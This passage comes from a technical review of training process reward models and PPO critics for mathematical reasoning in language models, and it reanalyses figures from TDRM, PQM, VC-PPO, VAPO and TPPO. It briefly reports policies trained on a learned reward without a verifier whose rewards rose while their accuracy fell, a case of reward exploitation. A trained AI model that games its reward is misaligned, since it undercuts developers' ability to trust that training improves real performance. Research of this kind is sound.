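Smaller changes in score don't by themselves make a value model more consistent or accurate, and in TDRM's case they may partly reflect a narrower range of scores. TDRM's scores were close to the ordinary PRM's low scores but much lower than its high ones. Multiplying the ordinary PRM's scores by 0.82 would lower the smoothness measure by the same 18% without changing any rankings.

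The three-step target could produce such a reduction in high scores because it assigns 0 to some correct steps shortly before an error. Lower scores might be an improvement, since PRM scores are often too high when read as probabilities of success. Testing this would require comparing the scores with the success rates of sampled completions.

The average score at each step number also suggests that some inconsistency remains. For both models, it followed a U shape and then dropped sharply in very long solutions. The U shape also appeared among solutions with correct answers. If the scores were true success probabilities, their average over a fixed set of correct solutions would never fall from one step to the next, because steps that raise the probability are overrepresented in successful solutions. Here, short solutions drop out of the set as the step number grows, which may explain some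 of the fall. The measurement is therefore worth repeating on solutions of equal length.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The selection experiments are a cleaner test of the training target, because the ordinary PRM and TDRM use the same cross-entropy loss but differ in whether the target is the step's label or the TD target. An outcome reward model is a second baseline. For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, each reward model chose from 128 or 1,024 solutions per problem written by a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model. For GSM8K, it chose from 128 solutions per problem written by a different Mistral model.

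| Test | Outcome model | Ordinary PRM | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-based evaluator, best of 128 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-based evaluator, best of 1,024 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| MATH-500, Llama-based evaluator, best of 128 | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| MATH-500, Llama-based evaluator, best of 1,024 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| GSM8K, best of 128 | 69.29 | 71.34 | 73.24 |

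TDRM beat the ordinary PRM in four of the five tests. The gain of "up to 6.6%" that Zhang, Cai and colleagues report is relative, and it compares TDRM's 58.4 with the outcome model's 54.8. Comparing TDRM with the ordinary PRM isolates the effect of the TD target, and the largest gain in that comparison on MATH-500 is 2.2 percentage points, or 11 of 500 problems. If the two evaluators had different outcomes on 60 problems, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight. The loss with the Llama-based evaluator is six problems, and the other two gains on MATH-500 are four each. The best evidence of an improvement among these results is the gain on GSM8K, which is 25 problems out of 1,319.

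The number of steps in the target affects the score as much as the switch to TD targets does. With the DeepSeek-based evaluator, the one-step, two-step and three-step versions scored 54.2, 55.4 and 54.2 in best-of-128, and 58.4, 56.2 and 56.8 in best-of-1,024. The one-step version has the highest score in the table, although its targets differ least from ordinary labels if training followed the printed formula. The three-step version, which was used for reinforcement learning, scored only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary PRM in best-of-1,024. In the TD(λ) variant, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.8 for both discount factors tested and was lower at 0.9.

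These results show no clear relation between the amount of bootstrapping and accuracy. Softer targets for some incorrect steps may help even without bootstrapping, much as soft labels keep information that hard labels discard. Training an ordinary PRM while randomly softening the targets for the same share of incorrect steps would test this.

TDRM also did better when the evaluator chose steps during generation. In this greedy tree search, Qwen2.5-Math-7B proposed 2, 4, 8 or 16 continuations at a time and the evaluator kept the best. TDRM's accuracy on MATH-500 rose with the number of continuations, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues report a largest gain of 23.7%. Each figure is an average over three runs.

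### Reinforcement learning on eight models

Reinforcement learning used GRPO to train the policy on 2,500 MATH problems of medium difficulty. In the main TDRM condition, each solution's reward was 0.8 times the verifier's reward plus 0.2 times the TD-trained PRM's score. (The pseudocode swaps these weights, but the training settings give the PRM 0.2.) The PRM's score is an unbounded logit, so it may influence the policy more or less than its weight implies.

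The PRM scored each solution only once, just before the last step, and GRPO gives all tokens in a solution the same advantage, so the policy never received separate feedback on individual steps. The experiment therefore tests whether adding a late PRM score to the verifier's reward helps, but not whether TD training improves credit assignment to individual steps.

The table lists each model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks before and after training.

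| Starting model | Before | Verifier alone | Ordinary PRM alone | TD-trained PRM alone | TD-trained PRM and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 23.8 |
| GLM4-9B | 36.8 | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 73.7 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1 | 35.8 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 27.5 | 47.6 |
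| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.2 | 43.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 67.4 |

The combination in the last column has the highest average on all eight models. But the main comparison is with the ordinary PRM alone, so the two conditions differ both in how the PRM was trained and in whether the verifier contributed. Isolating the effect of the TD targets would require a condition that combines the ordinary PRM with the verifier at the same weights, which the study does not include.

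The fifth column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. It appears to show the TD-trained PRM alone. Its label is only "w/ PRM", but the accompanying analysis is about the TD-trained PRM and uses "Ours" only for the combination with the verifier. Compared with the ordinary PRM, also without the verifier, the TD-trained PRM does better on three models, the same on one and worse on four.

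The losses are also larger than most of the gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.5 after training with the TD-trained PRM and 45.6 after training with the ordinary PRM. Both this model and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored lower on all five benchmarks with the TD-trained PRM than with the ordinary one. Across the eight models, the average was 35.8 with the TD-trained PRM and 38.5 with the ordinary one. The models averaged 36.2 before training, so training with the TD-trained PRM alone slightly lowered the average.

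If a policy ends up worse than it started, it was trained on a poor reward. Final accuracies don't show whether the policy exploited the PRM, because they don't show how the PRM's score changed. Still, these runs don't support the claim that TD targets make a PRM safe to optimize without a verifier. The best results came with a PRM weight of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed worse at both higher and lower weights.

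The gains from adding the TD-trained PRM to the verifier vary considerably between models. For the two DeepSeek models, the combination beat the verifier alone on every benchmark and raised the averages by 6.5 and 3.3 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose by 2.7 points, but nearly all of that came from AIME 2024, where the policy solved 11 of the 30 problems instead of 7. On MATH-500, which has far more problems, the combination scored below the verifier alone for five of the eight models.

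Differences of this size can also arise between runs. Results for GLM4-9B trained with the verifier alone appear twice, with averages of 40.8 and 40.6 but AIME scores of 16.7% and 6.7%. All five benchmarks count equally in the average, so one AIME problem moves it by 0.67 points, which is more than the gain for either of the two smallest models.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also emphasize that their method needed only 2,500 problems to match results that other methods reached with about 50,000. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination averaged 47.6, while SimpleRL, an earlier training recipe, averaged 46.6 with 50,100 problems. But with the same 2,500 problems, the verifier alone reached 44.9 and the ordinary PRM alone reached 45.6. Without training, a different prompt template raised the model from 31.5 to 38.4. Most of the saving in data therefore came from other parts of the setup.

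### Ranking steps instead of bootstrapping

Training a PRM to rank steps is another way to make the scores within a solution depend on one another. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) trains a process Q-value model (PQM) to score each correct step above the correct steps before it, and every incorrect step far below the starting point.

They derive this order from the same averaging that gives the Bellman equation. Suppose the reasoning so far is correct, and the policy makes an error in the next step 10% of the time. It eventually succeeds 80% of the time after a correct step and 10% of the time after an error. The current value is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it by 0.07 and an error lowers it by 0.63. The error changes the value more because the current value already reflects the 90% chance of a correct step. By the same argument, each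 further incorrect step after an error should lower the value again, because the policy has missed a chance to recover.

A model can satisfy this ranking without being Bellman consistent, because the ranking determines the direction of each change but barely constrains its size. The derivation also assumes that all correct next steps lead to the same chance of success, which is often false for real policies. Suppose step B in the A/B tree is a sound but laborious approach. It lowers the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.2, but PQM's ranking still puts it above the question because it is correct.

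Li and Li tested the ranking with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy their theorem assumes. They sampled 32 completions from each step of 256 solutions. The average success rate rose along correct steps, where it was generally above 0.5, and tended to fall along incorrect ones, where it was generally below 0.15. The ranking therefore fairly describes the average solution, but there can be many individual exceptions like step B.

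For training, PQM compares each correct step c with the other steps of the same solution:

loss(c) = −log( exp Q(c) / [Σ exp Q(c′) + Σ exp(Q(w) + ζ)] )

Q is the model's score as a logit. The first sum runs over the starting point, whose score is fixed at 0, the earlier correct steps, and c itself. The second sum runs over the incorrect steps w. The margin ζ raises the incorrect steps' scores in the loss, so training pushes them further down. If the only correct step scores 1 and the only incorrect step scores −2, the fraction is 0.71 without a margin and the loss is 0.35. With ζ = 4, the fraction drops to 0.24 and the loss rises to 1.41, even though the correct step already scores higher than the incorrect one.

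As a result, the scores can change abruptly. Li and Li show a seven-step solution with an algebra mistake in step 4. At the mistake, an ordinary PRM's score fell from 0.85 to 0.63, then drifted down to 0.40 by the end, while PQM's score, converted to the same scale, fell from 0.48 to 0.004. TDRM aims for more gradual changes, but a sharp drop is more accurate at a real mistake. PQM's scores still didn't follow its own ranking in this example. The three correct steps scored 0.42, 0.49 and 0.48, all below the 0.5 that corresponds to the starting point.

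Li and Li trained PQM and the ordinary PRM on the Math-Shepherd labels, then used each to choose among solutions generated by three policies. With 128 candidates per MATH-500 problem, accuracy was as follows.

| Policy that wrote the solutions | Ordinary PRM | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

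The largest gain, the headline 11.6 points, depends on the margin ζ and on a baseline whose accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 candidates to 39.8% with 128. PQM was slightly worse than the ordinary PRM on the other two policies with ζ = 2, but better on all three with ζ = 4. In a separate beam search, where the evaluator keeps the most promising partial solutions, PQM raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.6% with one policy and from 24.2% to 29.2% with another.

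The margin contributes much of this gain. In a separate set of runs on slightly less data, PQM without a margin scored 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% on the three policies, well below the ordinary PRM on the first two. Separating correct from incorrect steps therefore matters more than getting the whole order right. But a margin of 16 also hurt, with scores of 39.2%, 35.0% and 39.0%. Li and Li attribute this to the loss neglecting the order among correct steps, which suggests that this order matters somewhat too.

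Enforcing the predicted order among incorrect steps lowered accuracy, by 2.2 to 4.4 points at ζ = 4. Li and Li attribute this to the labels, because every step after the first error is marked incorrect without being checked. TDRM could have a similar problem wherever its data contain such labels, since a multi-step target passes errors in later labels back to earlier steps.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller advantage for PQM in *Linking Process to Outcome*, where they retrained PQM and an ordinary PRM on the same data with two base models. Across two benchmarks and five candidate counts, PQM won 10 of the 20 best-of-N comparisons, lost 9 and tied 1. In beam search, it won 20 of 24 comparisons, though never by more than 2.2 points. In reinforcement learning without a verifier, the policy's rewards rose while its accuracy fell with both models.

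PQM's scores were also harder to compare across questions. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues pooled the solutions to all questions and ranked them by score, PQM was worse than the ordinary PRM at placing correct solutions near the top. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.799 against the PRM's 0.845 on GSM-Plus, and 0.776 against 0.781 on MATH-500. This follows from the loss, which compares steps only within one solution and gives every question a starting score of 0 (0.5 after the sigmoid), whether the question is easy or nearly impossible.

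In their own method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), the model predicts the chance that each step goes wrong, given that every earlier step was right. The score of a partial solution is the product of its steps' chances of being right. With error chances of 5% and 10% in the first two steps, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Zhang, Shan and colleagues interpret this as the likelihood of eventually reaching the correct answer, but before the solution is complete, it is the probability that no error has occurred so far. The score starts at 1 for every question and can never rise, so it violates the Bellman equation in the same way as a perfect judge of step correctness.

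CRM nevertheless did better than PQM and the ordinary PRM in most of these tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and 100 samples per MATH-500 problem, beam search reached 64.1% with CRM, 61.1% with PQM and 60.1% with the ordinary PRM. An evaluator can therefore choose well among partial solutions even when its scores are not Bellman consistent.

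## Training a token-level critic during reinforcement learning

A critic trains alongside the policy, whereas the process reward models in the last section finish training before a policy learns from their scores. The critic has to keep adjusting its estimates because every policy update changes the true values. It also predicts a value at every token, so one long response contains thousands of predictions, and the policy's updates can use the TD errors between them directly.

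Developers choose λ separately for the critic's training targets and the policy's advantages. Several recent recipes set the critic's λ to 1, so the critic trains only on final outcomes and its loss no longer uses the Bellman equation.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. The advantage of the token chosen at prefix sₜ is a sum of TD errors, with smaller weights for later ones:

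Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … up to the end

This sum equals the TD(λ) target minus the critic's current prediction. The policy uses it as the advantage, and adding it to the prediction gives the critic's target. The earlier example of a correct solution with four predictions shows how much the advantages depend on λ.

| | First prefix | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
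| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.8 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +0.64 | +0.30 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.30 |

At λ = 0, the update makes the second choice less likely because the critic's prediction fell after it. At λ = 1, every advantage is the outcome minus the critic's prediction, so all four choices in this correct solution become more likely.

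With λ = 1, an error in the critic's prediction doesn't bias the policy's update. The prediction at sₜ is the same whichever token comes next, so an error in it shifts the advantages of all possible tokens equally. Because the tokens' probabilities must sum to 1, these shifts cancel on average and only add noise. With λ below 1, the advantage also contains predictions at later prefixes, which depend on the chosen token, so errors in them can favor the wrong token.

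The common default of λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robots and video games. On long text, it gives the outcome very little weight in the advantage estimates for early tokens. The weight is about 0.6% for a token 100 positions before the outcome and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for a token 1,000 positions before it. If the critic's targets use the same λ, the outcome also has almost no direct influence on the critic's predictions for early tokens.

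### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Under standard PPO, the responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, also fell.

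They blame the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score only finished responses and tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise along a response even when the chance of success stays the same, so the Bellman residual is positive at most prefixes.

At λ = 0.95, even a slow rise in the critic's predictions can outweigh the outcome in a token's advantage. Suppose the predictions climb by 1 over 2,000 tokens, or 0.0005 per token. This adds about 0.01 to the advantage of most tokens. A TD error of 1 at the end of the response adds less than that to the advantage of any token more than 90 positions earlier.

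Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias favors early tokens and so shortens the responses. But a bonus that every possible next token receives would cancel out, so the bias must affect some choices more than others, possibly including the choice to stop. Suppose the critic predicts −0.5 at an early prefix, where answering immediately would earn −0.2 on average and further reasoning would earn +0.2. Answering immediately gets an average advantage of −0.2 − (−0.5) = +0.3. Continuing gets only about +0.01, because its better outcome is so far away that it adds little to the advantage. The policy then learns to stop early although continuing would earn more.

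Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. It first trains the critic on responses from the frozen starting policy, with final outcomes as targets. During reinforcement learning, it then keeps the critic's λ at 1 and sets the policy's λ separately. The AIME results below come from runs with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy (%) |
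|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Pretraining the critic stopped the collapse in length, but accuracy depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

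The table gives good evidence for some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages, since λ = 0.99 beat λ = 1 by 12.5 points. The evidence for outcome-only critic targets is weaker. A version labeled as lacking separate λs also scored 29.4%, and it matches the run with a policy λ of 1 on three of the four reported scores, so it probably used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, no run combined a pretrained critic with bootstrapped targets, and the jump from 5.6% could come mostly from pretraining the critic.

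Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use a critic trained with any λ without additional bias. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction that GAE subtracts at the current prefix. When the policy's λ is below 1, its advantages also include predictions at later prefixes, and errors in those predictions cause bias.

### Adjusting λ to length, and sampling instead of a critic

The rule by which Qi and colleagues raise the policy's λ with the response length L comes from VAPO, a 2025 recipe from a larger team that included all five VC-PPO researchers:

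λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The outcome's weight at the first token of a long response is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of the response's length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives weights of 0.0045% for α = 0.1, 14% for α = 0.5 and 51% for α = 1.5. VAPO also keeps VC-PPO's pretrained critic and its separate λs for the policy and the critic.

Qi and colleagues tested this rule on its own in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed policy λ of 0.99, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall in this way, but the model learned more slowly. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. Results for VAPO as a whole are less consistent. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, it averaged 32.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, against 34.6%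 for plain PPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the two averaged nearly the same, at 37.6% and 37.5%.

VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids these problems by replacing the critic with completions sampled from intermediate prefixes. Its value estimates have no network approximation error, but they require extra generation throughout training. Sampled completions have since become a standard reference for judging critics. Wang and colleagues cite VinePPO for this practice, along with Hista and Numca, which Zizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026 to estimate prefix values.

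### Two outcome-trained critics from 2026

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* changes one part of PPO at a time. Qi and colleagues trained on 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve, so a sound training method should bring the reward close to 100%. Standard PPO didn't achieve this even with λ = 1, which means bootstrapping wasn't the only cause of instability.

The first fix changed PPO's clipping rule, which limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 to only 0.0012, or from 0.5 to 0.6, before the clip takes effect. DPPO, a variant of PPO, limits the absolute change in probability instead. Training with DPPO was stable at λ = 1 but became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where errors in the critic's predictions bias the policy's advantages.

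Qi and colleagues kept λ = 0.99 to stress-test the next changes. Their unbounded critic often predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting its output to this range let the training reward approach 100% even with bootstrapped targets, and then switching to outcome targets made training steadier still. Some of the damage from bootstrapping had therefore come from out-of-range predictions feeding into later targets.

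They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. When the policy solves its problems almost every time, typical advantages may be only ±0.02, and rescaling enlarges them fiftyfold, along with any errors in the critic. Without rescaling, the updates shrink as the policy improves. Held-out accuracy was also better without it.

On about 40,000 problems, the full recipe beat both a critic-based baseline and a version of GRPO with 16 responses per question. The recipe used only one response per question, with the same total number of responses. Restoring either the unbounded output or the rescaling hurt performance.

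*Le Critique* also trains its critic on outcomes but gives it information that the policy doesn't get. For a Sudoku puzzle, the critic gets the solved grid, so it can check each move against that grid instead of working out whether the partial grid still has a solution. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this information doesn't bias the policy's update at λ = 1 if it is independent, given the prefix, of the token the policy chooses next. A reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses to the same question together with their rewards, but the verifier's verdict on the current response does not.

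Four experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared critics with and without this information. The critic with it gave the highest final reward in all four, with the largest gain on Sudoku. The critic without it did worse than GRPO's group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on a program-reasoning task.

Venkatraman and colleagues propose Tether for cases where the critic is weak. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses in the group, with the weight chosen to best predict outcomes in earlier batches. In the paper's experiments, Tether beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks but did worse than the group-average baseline on Sudoku. The critic's weight ended highest on Sudoku, even though using the critic alone had worked worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that a poor critic early in training had already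 held the policy back, which fits VC-PPO's case for pretraining the critic. The critics in the Tether experiments had only 20 updates before the policy began to learn.

### The case for outcomes alone and the case for some bootstrapping

The best argument for outcome targets is still that the critic's errors can't feed back into its own training, and that bootstrapping helps less with text than with tasks where different paths lead to the same state. With enough data and capacity, a critic trained on outcomes would also become Bellman consistent, because it would learn the true values.

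In practice, however, critics train on limited data, and an outcome loss treats each prefix separately. A critic can correctly judge which questions are hard and still misjudge how each step changes the chance of success. Wang and colleagues found that a PPO critic trained only on outcomes predicted the direction of these changes no better than chance. Such errors matter most when the policy's λ is below 1, because the advantages then depend more on the predicted changes.

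The direct evidence for bootstrapping concerns the policy's advantages. Besides VC-PPO's result, Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which gives the outcome a weight of 40% at the start of an 8,192-token response. The lower λ clearly raised the reward with both kinds of critic, in runs with two random seeds. They point out that earlier studies, including DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, mostly compared λ = 1 with values that give the outcome almost no weight.

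The same criticism applies to the evidence on critic targets, since Qi and colleagues compared λ = 1 only with λ = 0.99. None of the ablations described here tests a critic λ much closer to 1, such as 0.9999, or one that rises with length. The ablations give good reasons to avoid heavy bootstrapping in a critic's targets, but they don't rule out a small amount.

### When a critic is worth its cost

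Wei and colleagues varied batch size, the policy's λ and the task together in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they estimate advantages. The critic's λ was 1 in every PPO run, and the critics received information hidden from the policy.

Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise in the policy's update but leaves any bias from the critic. Wei and colleagues describe this with two quantities. The alignment c is the cosine between a method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 means the same direction. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single response's gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately:

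c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose a bootstrapped critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With a batch of 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.33 for the critic and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.78 for the critic and 0.91 for GRPO. GRPO's expected cosine becomes higher than the critic's once the batch exceeds about 2,200 responses.

The results with language models follow this pattern. The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and their scores are averaged over five benchmarks. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, and their scores are averaged over two benchmarks.

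| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
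| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped version (α = 0.1) at a batch size of 1,024 but tied with the other two versions. On the terminal tasks, the critic stayed ahead until a batch size of 2,048, although each of those runs used only one training seed.

Varying episode length within two simulated control tasks separates the effect of length from other differences between tasks. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up and balances a pole, the batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO with α = 0.1 rose from 4 for episodes of 5 actions to 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions. In HalfCheetah, a more complex running task, the lightly bootstrapped versions still led at the largest batch size when episodes had 200 actions.

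Wei and colleagues also compared the gradients in HalfCheetah with a reference computed from about two million trajectories. PPO's alignment was always below GRPO's, and it fell more during training when bootstrapping was heavy. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Removing bootstrapping from the policy's advantages changed the control scores by at most 0.004 relative to α = 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. VC-PPO and *Le Critique*, by contrast, found gains just below λ = 1. The results may differ because 200 actions are few compared with thousands of tokens.

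The critic also has to save more compute than it uses. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared, but PPO still used less compute with them included. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. A critic is therefore most useful when generating responses takes a lot of compute and batches have to be small.

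### A critic that adds up changes

TPPO, short for tracking-value PPO, keeps the outcome targets and changes the form of the critic. Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. Each new token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success after token a is:

V(s′) = V(s) · Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s)

The chance of failure has the same form, with 1 − V(s) and Pr(a | s, failure). Dividing the first equation by the second removes Pr(a | s) and leaves the odds of success. Taking logarithms then gives:

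logit V(s′) − logit V(s) = log [Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s, failure)]

Here logit V is the log-odds, log(V/(1 − V)). In the A/B tree, 80% of successful solutions and 20% of failed ones begin with A, so choosing A adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds. The value at the question is 0.5, so the log-odds start at 0 and rise to 1.39, which corresponds to the correct value of 0.8.

The value of any prefix is then a running sum of such changes, mapped back to a probability by the sigmoid function σ. TPPO builds the critic in this form, with one network output f at each position:

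V̂(sₜ) = σ(f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₜ))

An ordinary critic produces each prediction from a separate output. Both kinds of critic can train on the final outcome. TPPO uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, and needs no extra samples or step labels.

The running sum changes how the outcome trains each output. If the four predictions in a correct response are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, their errors are −0.5, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.3. In an ordinary critic with a sigmoid and the same loss, each output receives a gradient proportional to its own error. In TPPO, each output's gradient also includes the errors of all later predictions, because the output is part of their sums. The four gradients are therefore proportional to −1.9, −1.4, −1.0 and −0.3.

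This form does not make the critic Bellman consistent. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a running sum in log-odds, where the first term is the log-odds of the first value and each later term is the change in log-odds from the previous value. The evaluator that swaps the values of A and B fits this form as well as the correct one does, with changes of −1.39 for A and +1.39 for B.

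If some possible next tokens raise the true value, others must lower it. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 among successful responses and also among failed ones, so they can't all be higher among successful responses than among failed ones. TPPO's critic has no such restriction. It can add 0.1 to the log-odds whichever token comes next, so that a prediction of 0.5 always rises to 0.525 and the Bellman residual is +0.025. Wang and colleagues note that the identity doesn't guarantee that the learned changes match the true ones.

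The critic's reported outputs suggest that such drift may be common. TPPO uses the same output layer for the starting log-odds and the later changes, because separate layers made training less stable. With the shared layer, the starting log-odds averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If that spread is across questions, the critic's prediction starts near 0.49 on almost every question, easy or hard. On a question the policy solves 90% of the time, the prediction must climb to 0.9 during the response without any good step to justify the rise.

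The later changes had a standard deviation of 0.0021. For the critic's estimate to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-odds must change by 4.4, about 2,100 times that standard deviation. Unless a few tokens produce exceptionally large changes, the estimate can reflect a sudden mistake only gradually over the tokens that follow.

### Whether better tracking explains TPPO's gains

To compare three critics on equal terms, Wang and colleagues trained them with the policy frozen. They sampled up to 128 continuations from each of nine points in a response, then checked whether each critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled success rate from one point to the next. The second column excludes changes in the sampled success rate smaller than one standard error.

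| Critic and loss | Direction correct, all nonzero changes (%) | Direction correct, clearer changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, squared error | 50.5 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 50.7 | 51.1 |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7 | 53.9 |

The 95% intervals for the last two critics overlap slightly in the first column, at 49.3–52.1 and 51.7–53.8. TPPO's critic gets the direction wrong almost half the time, which is only a little better than chance.

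The gains in the trained policies are much larger. The following scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Responses per question | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | – | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | – | 64.1 |

TPPO also beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points on five coding benchmarks. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it led PPO by 3.6 points and GRPO by 0.9.

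A two-point gain in direction accuracy could matter more than it seems. TPPO's critic beats chance by 2.7 points, almost four times the ordinary critic's 0.7, and training averages over millions of tokens. Noise in the sampled success rates also hides part of the difference. If the sampled direction is right 70% of the time, the measured accuracies correspond to true accuracies of about 57% and 52%. The measure also counts small and large changes equally, so it would miss an improvement confined to the steps that matter most.

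Experiments that vary the policy's λ give the best evidence that the predicted changes are useful. TPPO still outperformed PPO at λ = 0.95, and also at λ = 0 with advantages computed over whole segments of the response. In the λ = 0 case, the advantage of every segment except the final one comes only from the predicted change.

But the main runs used λ = 1 for the policy, where the critic affects only the noise in the updates and not their average direction, so even a large improvement in the critic may change little. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, a critic given the reference solution explained 97% of the variance in outcomes at the last token, compared with 53% for one without it. Yet the accuracy of the resulting policies on held-out training-set problems differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size. The best PPO version in those runs never beat GRPO by more than 2.7 points,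 whereas TPPO beats it by 6.2 and 7.4 points on the two base models.

Wang and colleagues also report that, from the second checkpoint on, the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with a sampled reference 15–20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This may not mean that TPPO's critic is much better, because each critic was judged on responses from its own policy, and the gain closely follows a difference between the two sets of responses.

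| Training step | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with a nonzero sampled change (points) | TPPO's lead in advantage sign accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| 300 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| 400 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 19.0 | 19.4 |

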